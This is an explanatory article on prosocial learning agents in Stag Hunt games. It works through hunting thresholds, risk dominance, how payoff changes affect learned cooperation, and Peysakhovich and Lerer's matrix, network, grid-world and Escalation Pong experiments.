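# Prosocial learning agents in Stag Hunt games, and whether their cooperation survives changes in payoffs

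## The Stag Hunt and how learning agents end up hunting or foraging

In the Stag Hunt, two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or do something safer, such as gathering mushrooms. If both hunt, they catch the stag and eat well. A player who hunts alone gets nothing or gets hurt, while a forager gets a modest meal whatever the other player does. The story goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Economists, biologists and philosophers have since used the game to describe situations in which everyone gains from a joint effort but nobody wants to be the only one who attempts it.

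Computer scientists took an interest in the game because artificial agents that learn by trial and error, when trained together, tend to settle on the safe choice even though both would earn more by hunting. One proposed remedy is to make an agent prosocial by adding some of its partner's reward to its own. Agents that learn to hunt may still stop if their payoffs or partners later change.

### The payoffs and the hunting threshold

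*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes the game with four payoffs. The table shows what the agent choosing the row receives. The game is symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the partner's payoffs.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | h | g |
| Agent forages | c | m |

A generalised Stag Hunt is any such game with h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting together gives the highest payoff (h) and hunting alone gives the lowest (g). A forager gets at least as much when the partner hunts (c) as when both forage (m), and in many versions c and m are equal.

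Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. If both hunt, a player who switches to foraging drops from h to c. If both forage, a player who switches to hunting drops from m to g. If one hunts and the other forages, either player would gain by switching to match the other, so that outcome is not stable.

How sure must an agent be of its partner before hunting is worth the risk? Suppose the partner hunts with probability p. Hunting then earns ph + (1 − p)g on average and foraging earns pc + (1 − p)m, so hunting is better when

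p(h − c) > (1 − p)(m − g).

On the left is what an agent gains by joining a partner who hunts, and on the right what it loses by hunting alone, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the hunting threshold:

p* = (m − g) / (h + m − g − c).

This threshold applies to a selfish agent, which counts only its own reward. An agent that also values its partner's reward has a lower threshold.

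Peysakhovich and Lerer's simplest experiment fixes h = 2 and c = m = 1 and varies g, the payoff for hunting alone. The threshold is then (1 − g)/(2 − g), which rises quickly as g falls. The last three columns below are for two agents whose initial guesses about each other are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Percentages are rounded.

| g | p* | Both guesses above p* | Both below p* | One on each side |
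|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| −6 | 0.875 | 2% | 77% | 22% |
| −10 | 0.917 | 1% | 84% | 15% |

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's basic model, each agent picks the better action given its guess about its partner, watches what the partner does, and moves its guess toward that action. Two agents that both start above p* will hunt, see each other hunt, and grow more confident that the other will keep hunting. If both start below p*, they will forage and grow less confident. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. The pairs of starting guesses that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. The table shows the hunting basin shrinking from a sizeable region to one where a random pair would rarely start.

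### From beliefs to trial and error

Most of the agents in this field do not hold explicit guesses about their partners. They learn by reinforcement: an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action. Policy gradient methods make the adjustment directly. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent changes the parameters θ of its policy π in proportion to

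(r − b) ∇ log π(a),

where the gradient term is the direction in which θ must move to make action a more likely, and b is a baseline, usually something close to the average reward. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) describes r − b as a measure of how much better or worse the result was than the baseline. An action that beat the baseline becomes more likely and one that fell short becomes less likely.

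Suppose g = −10 in the running example and both agents still hunt half the time, as newly initialised agents roughly do. The baseline, their average reward, is then −1.5. A joint hunt earns 3.5 more than this and foraging earns 2.5 more, but hunting alone earns 8.5 less. On average, hunting therefore falls 2.5 below the baseline and foraging 2.5 above it, so both agents drift towards foraging, even though joint hunting gives each of them the highest reward.

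In general, policy gradient changes an agent's probability of hunting by an average amount proportional to y − p*, where y is the probability that its partner hunts. So the same threshold applies, but to the partner's actual behaviour rather than the agent's guess about it.

The usual way to train several such agents together is reactive training (also called independent learning), in which each agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, criticize classical reinforcement learning for assuming a stationary environment and not accounting for other agents adapting. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes independent learning algorithms for ignoring that several agents' actions affect what happens. According to Peysakhovich and Lerer,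 reactive training works very well when one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, it isn't guaranteed to do so. If a group of reactive learners settles on fixed actions, those actions form a Nash equilibrium, but in a Stag Hunt that could mean everyone hunting or everyone foraging.

The shifting environment is especially damaging in the Stag Hunt because each agent's doubt about the other reinforces the other's doubt. When g = −2, hunting pays better than foraging only if the other agent hunts with probability above 0.75. If two agents each hunt with probability 0.70, hunting earns 0.8 on average against 1 for foraging, so each agent hunts slightly less. This lowers the other's expected payoff from hunting, and the other then cuts back further. If a single adjustable number sets each probability through a logistic curve and the step size is 1, successive average updates take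 both agents from 0.700 to 0.691, 0.680 and 0.667, with each drop larger than the last. If the same agents start at 0.80, their probabilities of hunting rise instead. Peysakhovich and Lerer's intuition is that "even a slight amount of doubt" is enough to make an agent play safe. This is true of the harsher payoffs but rather overstated for the mild ones, since an agent needs only a little over 8% doubt to prefer foraging at g = −10 but needs 50% at g = 0.

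The game has a third equilibrium, in which both agents hunt with probability exactly p* and are indifferent between the two actions. It lies on the boundary between the two basins, and the smallest deviation sends the agents away from it. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that ordinary learners never settled there, although their algorithm could in principle learn to randomise.

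The payoff g does not appear in either stable outcome. Two agents that always hunt earn 2 each, and two that always forage earn 1 each, whether g is 0 or −10. Agents receive g while they are still learning, when their choices are mixed and one often hunts alone, and that is when the outcome is decided. The payoff c can also affect the outcome without appearing in it, whenever c differs from m. If g stays at 0 and c rises from 1 to 1.9, foraging while the partner hunts becomes nearly as good as hunting too, and p* rises from 0.50 to 0.909, almost as high as it was with g = −10. The rewards of trained agents would differ between these games only if the agents settled on different outcomes.

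### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in their 1988 book on choosing between equilibria, gave names to the two considerations that pull apart here. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that pays every player most, which in a generalised Stag Hunt is always joint hunting. Risk dominance compares what a player loses by deviating from each equilibrium. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, give the condition for a symmetric game: in the notation used here, joint hunting is risk-dominant if h − c > m − g, and joint foraging is if the inequality runs the other way. That is the same as asking whether p* lies below or above one half, and so which equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer has these labels the wrong way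 round.)

In the running example h − c is always 1, while m − g is 1, 3, 7 and 11 for the four values of g. Neither outcome is risk-dominant at g = 0, and foraging is risk-dominant at the other three values. The generalised Stag Hunt allows either outcome to be risk-dominant, although many accounts treat foraging as risk-dominant by definition. For example, with h = 10, c = m = 1 and g = 0, the threshold is only 0.1, so hunting has the larger basin of attraction as well as the better payoff.

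Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that when individuals in a large population occasionally change actions at random, these mutations select the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a population of 100 with p* = 0.75, about 25 hunters must switch to foraging by chance before the rest follow, but about 75 foragers must switch to hunting by chance to bring hunting back. As mutations become rarer, the return to hunting becomes far less likely than the shift to foraging, so the population spends nearly all its time foraging. Mailath and colleagues also note that the payoff-dominant equilibrium is selected when both actions have the same worst case. This exception does not apply to a Stag Hunt, where the worst case is g for a hunter and m for a forager.

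This result concerns the very long run, whereas the outcome for two agents in a training run of fixed length depends a good deal on where they start. It also assumes that agents care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average with (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where R is the uncertain payoff. A positive β gives extra weight to good results and a negative β to bad ones. In the running example with g = −2, their formula puts the threshold at about 0.36 for β = 1 and about 0.97 for β = −1, compared with 0.75 for a risk-neutral agent, so attitude to risk can move the basins a long way even when the payoffs don't change. They prove that sufficiently risk-seeking populations end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

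In a few recent experiments, the threshold roughly predicts what trained agents do. The learners in *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used PPO, a policy gradient method, in a game with p* = 0.6. They settled on foraging for a reward of 2, although hunting together would have paid 5. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) used h = 5, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0, which puts p* at 0.5, and three algorithms reached joint hunting in all 30 runs. The figures published for the PPO game imply c = 3 and g = −1, so the two games differ only in the payoff for hunting alone. However, the algorithms also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that payoff, and the remaining algorithms in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* did not converge consistently with the same payoffs. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026),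 which also had a threshold of 0.5, the baseline pairs all ended up hunting, while some pairings of other agents foraged.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the learning rule more cleanly in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. They ran two learning rules from the same grid of 441 starting points in the same Stag Hunt. Ordinary policy gradient reached joint hunting from 27.0% of them. Meta-MAPG, in which each agent takes into account how its present behaviour will affect its partner's later learning, reached it from 42.6%. A basin of attraction therefore depends on both the game and the learning rule, and p* alone does not determine its shape when the two agents start far apart.

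### What a change in payoffs can mean

Claims that cooperation is "robust to payoffs" can refer to three quite different situations:

1. Researchers train new agents from scratch on each set of payoffs and compare where they end up. Peysakhovich and Lerer do this when they vary g. Such runs show which payoffs let hunting emerge, but no agent in them ever experiences a change.
2. Researchers alter the payoffs for agents that have already learned something, either partway through training or after it. The agents carry their old policies into the new game, and an established habit of hunting may hold at payoffs where new agents would never have acquired it.
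3. The change is large enough that the game is no longer a Stag Hunt, for instance because c now exceeds h.

Suppose agents keep learning after the payoffs change, and each hunts with probability q at the moment of the change. Learning makes both hunt more if q is above the new threshold p*, and less if q is below it. The old payoffs matter only through their effect on q. Two agents that learned at g = 0 and now hunt 90% of the time will keep hunting if g falls to −6, where the threshold is 0.875, but will learn to forage if g falls to −10, where the threshold is 0.917. Newly initialised agents, which hunt about half the time, would learn to forage in both games.

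Because h is greater than c, p* stays below 1 however far g, the payoff for hunting alone, falls. A pair that always hunted would therefore keep hunting after any such fall. Learning agents seldom hunt every time, since most keep some randomness in order to explore. An agent that picks an action at random one time in five and otherwise hunts has a q of 0.9.

The condition describes the average direction of learning, so a pair just above the threshold could still switch to foraging after a run of bad luck. If the two agents hunt at different rates and the new threshold falls between those rates, the outcome depends on the learning rule, as before. An agent whose policy no longer updates will keep hunting whatever the payoffs are, so its persistence isn't evidence that hunting is still a good idea.

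No value of q is high enough if the change turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which c > h > m > g. Foraging (usually called defecting) then gives a higher payoff whether the partner hunts or forages. A selfish agent gains by deserting even a perfectly reliable partner, so joint hunting is no longer an equilibrium in a single play. The formula for p* also stops working. With h = 2, m = 1 and g = 0, setting c = 2.5 gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach, while c = 3.5 gives −2, which could be misread as meaning that hunting is always worthwhile. The inequality the formula came from is safer to use. When c > h, its left side is never positive and its right side is never negative, so hunting is never the better choice.

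In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who can respond to each other's past choices can sustain cooperation, since the threat of future defection can make cooperating the better choice. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that such strategies create no better equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, because hunting together is already an equilibrium. Their agents play the game repeatedly, but past play affects their choices only through what they have learned.

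## Making one agent care about its partner's reward

A designer who wants agents to hunt can rarely change the game, and often controls only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore study the effect of changing a single agent's reward. Earlier researchers had found that two agents are more likely to end up hunting if both maximise their joint reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer make only one agent prosocial and leave its partner to learn selfishly. They argue that this can benefit even a designer who cares only about the prosocial agent's own payoff.

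The prosocial agent learns from

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward,

where α is its level of prosociality. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 is selfless. The game itself still pays what it did before. Only the number that the learning algorithm receives is different.

### How prosociality lowers the threshold

If both agents take the same action, they earn the same amount, so U is h or m whatever α is. Prosociality matters only when one agent hunts and the other forages. A prosocial agent that hunts alone values the outcome at (1 − α)g + αc instead of g, because its partner gets c. If it forages while its partner hunts, it values the outcome at (1 − α)c + αg instead of c, because its partner gets g. Prosociality therefore makes hunting alone less bad for the agent and makes leaving its partner to hunt alone less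 attractive.

If the partner hunts with probability p, the prosocial agent does better by hunting when

ph + (1 − p)[(1 − α)g + αc] > p[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)m.

Collecting the terms in p makes α drop out of their coefficient, leaving p(h + m − g − c) > (m − g) − α(c − g). The hunting threshold is therefore

p*(α) = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

With α = 0, this is the selfish threshold from the previous section. The threshold falls linearly as α rises, because c is greater than g. In the running example, where h = 2 and c = m = 1, the formula simplifies to (1 − α) times the selfish threshold, so α = 0.5 halves it.

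| g | Threshold at α = 0 | Threshold at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| −6 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| −10 | 0.917 | 0.458 |

The last column stays below one half however far g falls, and the same is true in every generalised Stag Hunt. An agent with α = 0.5 assigns the same value, (c + g)/2, to hunting alone and to leaving its partner to hunt alone. If the partner hunts exactly half the time, these two outcomes cancel and the agent's choice depends only on whether h is larger than m. Since it is, the agent prefers to hunt at p = 0.5, so its threshold is below one half. Joint hunting is therefore risk-dominant for a pair of such agents, whatever the payoffs.

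Prosociality lowers the threshold further below one half when the agent's reluctance to hunt comes from the temptation to forage while its partner hunts than when it comes from the danger of hunting alone. The previous section had two games with selfish thresholds of about 0.91, one with g = −10 and one with g = 0 and c = 1.9. Setting α to 0.5 lowers the first threshold to 0.458 and the second to 0.045. Compared with both agents foraging, an agent that hunts alone in the second game loses 1 while its partner gains 0.9, so the pair loses only 0.1 in total. In the first game, the agent loses 11 and its partner gains nothing.

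### When hunting is never worse

Setting p*(α) to zero gives the level of prosociality at which hunting is never worse than foraging, whatever the partner does:

α* = (m − g) / (c − g).

Because c is at least as large as m, α* always lies above 0 and no higher than 1.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove in Theorem 1 that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either player becomes more prosocial. They also prove that if either agent's α reaches some threshold of at most 1, joint hunting is the only interior attractor. "Interior" excludes starting points where an agent is already certain what its partner will do.

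The proof first shows that prosociality adds no new equilibria where the agents could get stuck. Joint hunting remains an equilibrium at any α because it gives both players their highest payoff. An outcome where one hunts and the other forages is never an equilibrium, because the forager would always rather join the hunt. Only the two thresholds are left to consider, and both fall as α rises. Once one agent hunts regardless of what its partner does, even a selfish partner will hunt too, because h is greater than c.

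A corollary extends the result to symmetric games with more than two actions. It applies when players match actions in every pure equilibrium and any two actions on their own form a generalised Stag Hunt. The actions can then be ranked by what two players earn when they match. A sufficiently prosocial agent prefers the better action in every pair, so it settles on the best action overall and its partner follows.

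When c = m, as in the running example and the traditional story, α* is 1, so for the guarantee to hold, the agent must ignore its own reward completely. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against values near 1, because in more complicated games such an agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair. Their experiments use only α = 0 and α = 0.5. With α up to 0.5, an agent sacrifices its own reward only when this raises the pair's total. But α = 0.5 reaches α* only if c + g is at least 2m, meaning that a lone hunter and a forager together earn at least as much as two foragers. No version of the running example meets this condition, so at α = 0.5 the theorem guarantees only a larger hunting basin there.

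### Teaching a selfish partner

Making one agent prosocial doesn't change its partner's threshold for hunting. At g = −10, a selfish partner gains by hunting only if the prosocial agent hunts more than 91.7% of the time. The prosocial agent has to keep hunting, often alone, until the partner learns that it is reliable. Each lone hunt earns it 11 less than foraging would, and each later joint hunt earns only 1 more, so it takes eleven joint hunts to make up for one lone hunt.

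The belief model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much one prosocial agent helps. The table shows the share of starting points certain to lead to each outcome when neither, one or both agents have α = 0.5, with the same random initial guesses as before.

| g | Hunting certain: none / one / both | Foraging certain: none / one / both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 38% / 56% | 25% / 13% / 6% |
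| −2 | 6% / 16% / 39% | 56% / 28% / 14% |
| −6 | 2% / 7% / 32% | 77% / 38% / 19% |
| −10 | 1% / 5% / 29% | 84% / 42% / 21% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the region of starting points from which the pair is certain to forage. At the harsher payoffs, though, it adds little to the region from which the pair is certain to hunt, and the outcome depends on the learning rule for more than half of all starting points.

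It isn't obvious that policy gradient will lead both agents to hunt when only one is prosocial. Suppose g = −2 and both agents start by hunting half the time. Hunting is then worth 0.5 more than foraging to the prosocial agent, but 1 less to its selfish partner, so on average the partner moves towards foraging about twice as fast as the prosocial agent moves towards hunting. The partner's hunting rate drops below 0.375, where the prosocial agent also starts to prefer foraging, well before the prosocial agent's rate reaches 0.75, where the partner would start to prefer hunting. Both then learn to forage. At g = −10, the partner's initial preference for foraging is ten times as strong as the prosocial agent's preference for hunting. Two prosocial agents starting from the same point would, on average, learn to hunt in either game.

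A single prosocial agent was more effective in the experiment than this calculation suggests. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs by policy gradient for 400 rounds from random starting policies, averaged behaviour over the last 50 rounds, and repeated this 300 times. They varied g and the number of prosocial agents. Selfish pairs did badly when the payoff for hunting alone was low. Making one agent prosocial increased joint hunting almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed joint hunting. Random starting policies probably explain part of the difference from the calculation, since some of the prosocial agents will have begun as frequent hunters. Luck in the early rounds could also move a pair across the boundary in either direction.

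Measuring only the last 50 rounds also leaves out the prosocial agent's earlier losses. It would lose 330 from thirty lone hunts at g = −10, and hunting jointly in all of the other 370 rounds would only just make up for that. Peysakhovich and Lerer's claim that an agent can benefit from being prosocial is explicitly about its payoff after learning has settled, so it is useful to a designer who expects the agents to interact for a long time.

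Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested a similar idea in a Stag Hunt with h = 4, c = 3 and g = −1. Their cooperative agent, which does not see its partner's reward, estimates how well the partner is doing by applying its own value function with the roles swapped, and adds this estimate to its own value. Two ordinary PPO learners together earned 4 per round out of a possible 8. When a PPO learner faced a permanently cooperative agent, the learner averaged 3.8 and the cooperative agent 2.9. This is roughly what would result if the cooperative agent always hunted and its partner joined in 78% of the time.

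Morri and colleagues call this gap exploitation, which seems the wrong word for a Stag Hunt because a partner that foraged earned 3 when it could have earned 4 by hunting. The cooperative agent's reward varied widely (standard deviation 1.7), so it is more likely that the partner learned to hunt in most runs but not in a few.

An agent can also lead its partner to hunt by accounting for how the partner learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper, 90% of ordinary pairs in a repeated Stag Hunt settled on the poorer outcome, and the average reward was 1.30. When one agent was a "shaper", trained to influence its partner's learning, the pairs consistently hunted and both agents earned about 3.96. Meta-MAPG, which Shcherbinin and colleagues used to enlarge the hunting basin, relies on a similar principle. Researchers disagree about whether prosocial rewards are needed.

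### More than two agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer next placed five agents on a network. In each round, an agent chooses one action, plays it against all its neighbors, and learns from its combined payoff. In the star network, four outer agents are connected only to a central one. Making just the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In the fully connected network, where everyone plays everyone else, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

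The thresholds explain the difference. In the star, the central agent is an outer agent's only partner, so if the centre hunts reliably, the outer agent does better by hunting too. In the fully connected network, a reliable hunter is only one of four neighbours. At g = −2, a selfish agent needs its neighbours to hunt 75% of the time on average for hunting to be the better choice. If one of them always hunts, the other three still need to average 67%. At g = −10, one reliable hunter lowers the requirement for the others only from 91.7% to 88.9%.

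Prosociality did worst in the weak-link game. Each of five players chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If A is above 1, everyone does best when all choose 5, but any effort level that everyone shares is an equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran 100 replicates, varying A and the number of prosocial agents. Each prosocial agent combined its own reward with the group's average. Even when A was high and every agent was prosocial, the agents still coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium.

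With only two players, the weak-link game would satisfy the corollary, because any two effort levels form a generalised Stag Hunt with c = m. With five, an extra unit of effort has no benefit unless the other four all choose at least the higher level. If every agent starts by picking its effort at random, the chance that the other four all choose 3 or more is 1 in 16, so going from 2 to 3 raises a selfish agent's average reward only if A is above 16. Giving equal weight to the group's average reward lowers this threshold to 9.6. Going from 4 to 5 requires an A of 1,296 for the selfish agent and about 778 for the prosocial one. Prosociality reduces the required multiplier by 40% at every step, but this still leaves it far too high for the top step.

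### Changing the payoffs within the Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer never changed g for agents they had already trained, but the threshold formula predicts what would happen. If g fell to −10, two selfish agents that each hunt 90% of the time would learn to forage, because they would be just below the new threshold of 91.7%. If one of them had α = 0.5, its threshold would be 45.8%, so it would have a strong incentive to hunt even more often. Its partner's expected reward would be only 0.2 lower from hunting than from foraging, so the partner's hunting rate would fall very slowly. The prosocial agent would soon hunt more than 91.7% of the time, and its partner would then start hunting more often again.

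So one prosocial agent could keep a pair cooperating after a payoff change that would end cooperation between two selfish agents, but only if it can hunt more often than it did before the change. If continued exploration caps its hunting at 90%, its partner keeps drifting towards foraging. Once the partner hunts less than 45.8% of the time, the prosocial agent starts shifting towards foraging too.

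Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes neither p*(α) nor α*, which is an advantage over some other ways of encouraging cooperation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in a Prisoner's Dilemma before and after rescaling its payoffs. A method in which agents learn to give each other incentives produced cooperation with the original payoffs but deteriorated with the rescaled ones, because the learned incentives were tied to the old scale. Inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for receiving more or less reward than the others, failed in both versions. A fixed α avoids the problem of scale in principle, although larger rewards can still change how quickly an algorithm learns.

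*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) establishes the same invariance for the "self-interest level", the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep and still resolve a dilemma by exchanging the rest. When two players exchange a fixed share of their rewards, each has the same objective as under a prosocial reward. In games too complicated for a payoff table, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates this level by training selfish agents, then gradually increasing the share they exchange until their behaviour changes. A designer could choose α in much the same way.

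### When the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the payoffs become h = 2, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with α = 0.5 always hunts, because it values hunting at 2 and foraging at 1.5 if its partner hunts, and hunting at 1.5 and foraging at 1 if its partner forages. A selfish partner always forages, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma. The prosocial agent therefore gets 0 each round and its partner gets 3, whereas two selfish agents would get 1 each.

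Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in such a game. More training would not help, because the agent has already learned to maximize its reward. The pair's total is 3 when the agent is exploited and 2 when both forage, so the utility U is higher under exploitation.

Two prosocial agents do much better. Hunting remains the best response to a hunter as long as

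α > (c − h) / (c − g).

With the other payoffs unchanged, a pair with α = 0.5 would keep hunting until c reached 4. At that point a lone hunter and a forager together earn as much as two hunters, and joint hunting stops being the best outcome for the pair.

Results from a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment closely match this condition. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents that predict a partner's next move from past play and then weigh both players' expected payoffs, using the same formula as U. With h = 3, c = 5, m = 1 and g = 0, the condition requires α above 0.4. When both agents had the same α, mutual cooperation passed 50% of rounds near α = 0.40 and 80% by α = 0.50. When an agent with α = 0.6 faced a selfish one, it earned 0 per round and its partner earned 5. A better model of the partner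 did not protect the prosocial agent, because its fixed α kept it from giving less weight to its partner's payoff.

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let α evolve instead. Their simulated agents choose actions according to U but reproduce according to the payoffs they actually receive. The population starts out entirely selfish. With h = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, agents that always cooperate took over while the game was a Stag Hunt. They still dominated when c rose somewhat past 3, which made the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not once c reached 4.

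In this model, conditional cooperators keep selfish agents in check by hunting with prosocial partners and foraging with selfish ones. Their α is high enough that they hunt with a partner who hunts, but too low for them to hunt with one who forages. In the notation used here, it lies between (c − h)/(c − g) and α*. That range vanishes when c reaches h + m − g, which is 4 with these payoffs. The model also assumes that every agent knows its partner's α, so being selfish reduces an agent's reward. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's setting, the partner cannot see α and loses nothing by being selfish.

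Learning agents can get a similar effect by responding to what the partner does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with h = 3, c = 4, m = 1 and g = 0, Morri and colleagues' permanently cooperative agent averaged 0.7, while the PPO learner it played against averaged 3.7. They then gave the agent a second, defecting policy. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. When the total passes a limit, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperating. The PPO learner came to cooperate with this agent almost all the time, and the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. With the same rule, pairs earned at least 7.98 out of 8 in the Stag Hunt. Concern for the partner was the same in both versions of the agent, so the improvement came from the threat of withdrawing cooperation.

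### Stubborn partners, noisy rewards and unequal work

Peysakhovich and Lerer note that even in a true Stag Hunt, an agent is better off selfish if its partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt. For example, if the partner always hunts half the time and g = −10, an agent with α = 0.5 will hunt, because the partner's hunting rate is above the agent's threshold of 0.458. The agent then earns −4 on average, although foraging would earn it 1. It hunts despite this loss because doing so spares the partner from hunting alone.

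If the partner always forages, the same agent eventually switches to foraging, though in a milder game it might not. With h = 2, c = 1.9, m = 1 and g = 0.5, α* is only 0.36, so an agent with α = 0.5 would hunt alone indefinitely, earning half of what it could by foraging.

Their other caveat is that in many environments an agent's actions only weakly affect what others earn. Adding the others' rewards to its own then mostly adds noise that the agent cannot control, which makes it harder to tell which of its actions worked and slows learning.

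A prosocial reward also requires knowing what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees the others do. One test used Clean Up, a game in which agents earn rewards by eating apples, but apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, which earns no reward. Selfish agents rarely cleaned. Five prosocial agents with access to one another's true rewards collected 1,530 apples, the most of any group, but the two that earned the least did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing.

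All five agents were prosocial, so no selfish partner was taking advantage of the others. Each was rewarded for the others' average outcome, which does not depend on how they divide the work. The problem cannot arise in a symmetric Stag Hunt, where everyone who joins the hunt earns h. When Mohamed and colleagues used estimated rewards to adjust the agents' policy updates directly, the poorest agent's return rose to 83. A version based on inequity aversion divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, but produced about 12% fewer apples.

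## Prosocial agents in grid worlds and a video game

On a grid or a screen, an agent has to reach the stag one move at a time and arrive when its partner does, whereas in a payoff table it only has to choose "hunt". Researchers describe such settings as Markov games. At each step, every agent observes the state of the game (for example, where everything is on the board), makes a move and may receive a reward, and the moves help determine the next state. A policy now gives the probability of each move in every state. There are usually too many states to list, so a neural network computes these probabilities, and policy gradient adjusts the network's weights.

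An untrained agent in the matrix game hunts about half the time, so it soon experiences every payoff in the table. But on a grid, an untrained network moves more or less at random and may go a long time without taking part in a joint hunt. The theorem on prosociality doesn't cover such games, so Peysakhovich and Lerer tested its prediction in four of them.

### The four games

Three of the games put two agents on a 5×5 grid. In Markov Stag Hunt, the grid also contains a stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant earns 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each earns 5 points and the stag reappears elsewhere. An agent that steps on the stag alone receives a penalty, which corresponds to −g in the payoff table. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent but cannot catch one that keeps moving away.

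In Harvest, plants appear at random, up to four at a time. Each starts young and has a fixed chance of ripening at every step. Once mature, it has a fixed chance of dying at every step. The two chances vary between versions of the game, but a plant always lives 20 steps on average. A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents, whoever picks it. Both agents do better by waiting, but an agent that waits may lose the plant to a less patient partner.

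Escalation begins with one lit square. When both agents step on it together, each earns 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. The game ends when either agent leaves the path, and its partner loses points equal to a multiplier times the length of their streak, so the potential loss grows with each step while the reward stays at 1 point. Later researchers used Escalation and Monster-Hunt, a relative of Markov Stag Hunt, to test training on altered payoffs.

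Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the Atari video game. Both players earn 1 point whenever either hits the ball. If one misses, the other loses points in proportion to the number of hits so far, whereas in ordinary Pong that player would score.

In all four games, both agents started with random networks and learned by playing each other. On the grids, they learned from batches of 64 episodes. Training lasted 200,000 episodes in Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, averaging 250 steps each, and 500,000 episodes of at most 50 steps in Escalation. A Markov Stag Hunt run therefore contained about 50 million steps, compared with 400 rounds in the matrix game. The Pong agents learned directly from the screen over 380,000 games, which took three to four hours on a 40-core machine. Agents didn't have to remember the length of the streak in either version of Escalation, because the grid agents received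 the number as part of the state and a patch in the middle of the Pong screen grew brighter with each hit.

### One prosocial agent or two

Peysakhovich and Lerer again compared selfish pairs, pairs with one prosocial agent and pairs with two, using α = 0.5. As before, they trained new agents at each level of risk.

Overall, as in the matrix game, greater risk led to less coordination, and prosocial rewards helped the agents reach better outcomes. The benefit was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt, where making one agent prosocial made little difference, and in Harvest at extremely high risk. At other levels of risk in Harvest, making one agent prosocial could help.

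Harvest suits a single prosocial agent partly because of its payoffs. A simplified version of the game has one young plant that both agents can reach, and leaves out the delay before the plant ripens and the chance that it dies unpicked. If both agents wait, each gets 2. If only one waits, it gets 0 and its partner gets 1. If both grab, each gets the plant half the time, for an average of 0.5. This is a generalised Stag Hunt with h = 2, c = 1, m = 0.5 and g = 0, and the formula from the previous section gives α* = 0.5, the same value as in the experiment. A prosocial agent therefore loses nothing by waiting in this simplified game, whatever its partner does.

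Peysakhovich and Lerer emphasise a different advantage, that agents can easily find good outcomes by accident. An agent moving at random will often step on a mature plant and collect 2 points without any coordination, especially if plants spend most of their lives mature. If one agent already waits, its partner finds even more mature plants and easily learns to wait too. When plants mature only shortly before they die, these accidents become rare and a patient agent may not reach the plant in time. This is probably why prosociality helped so little at the highest risk.

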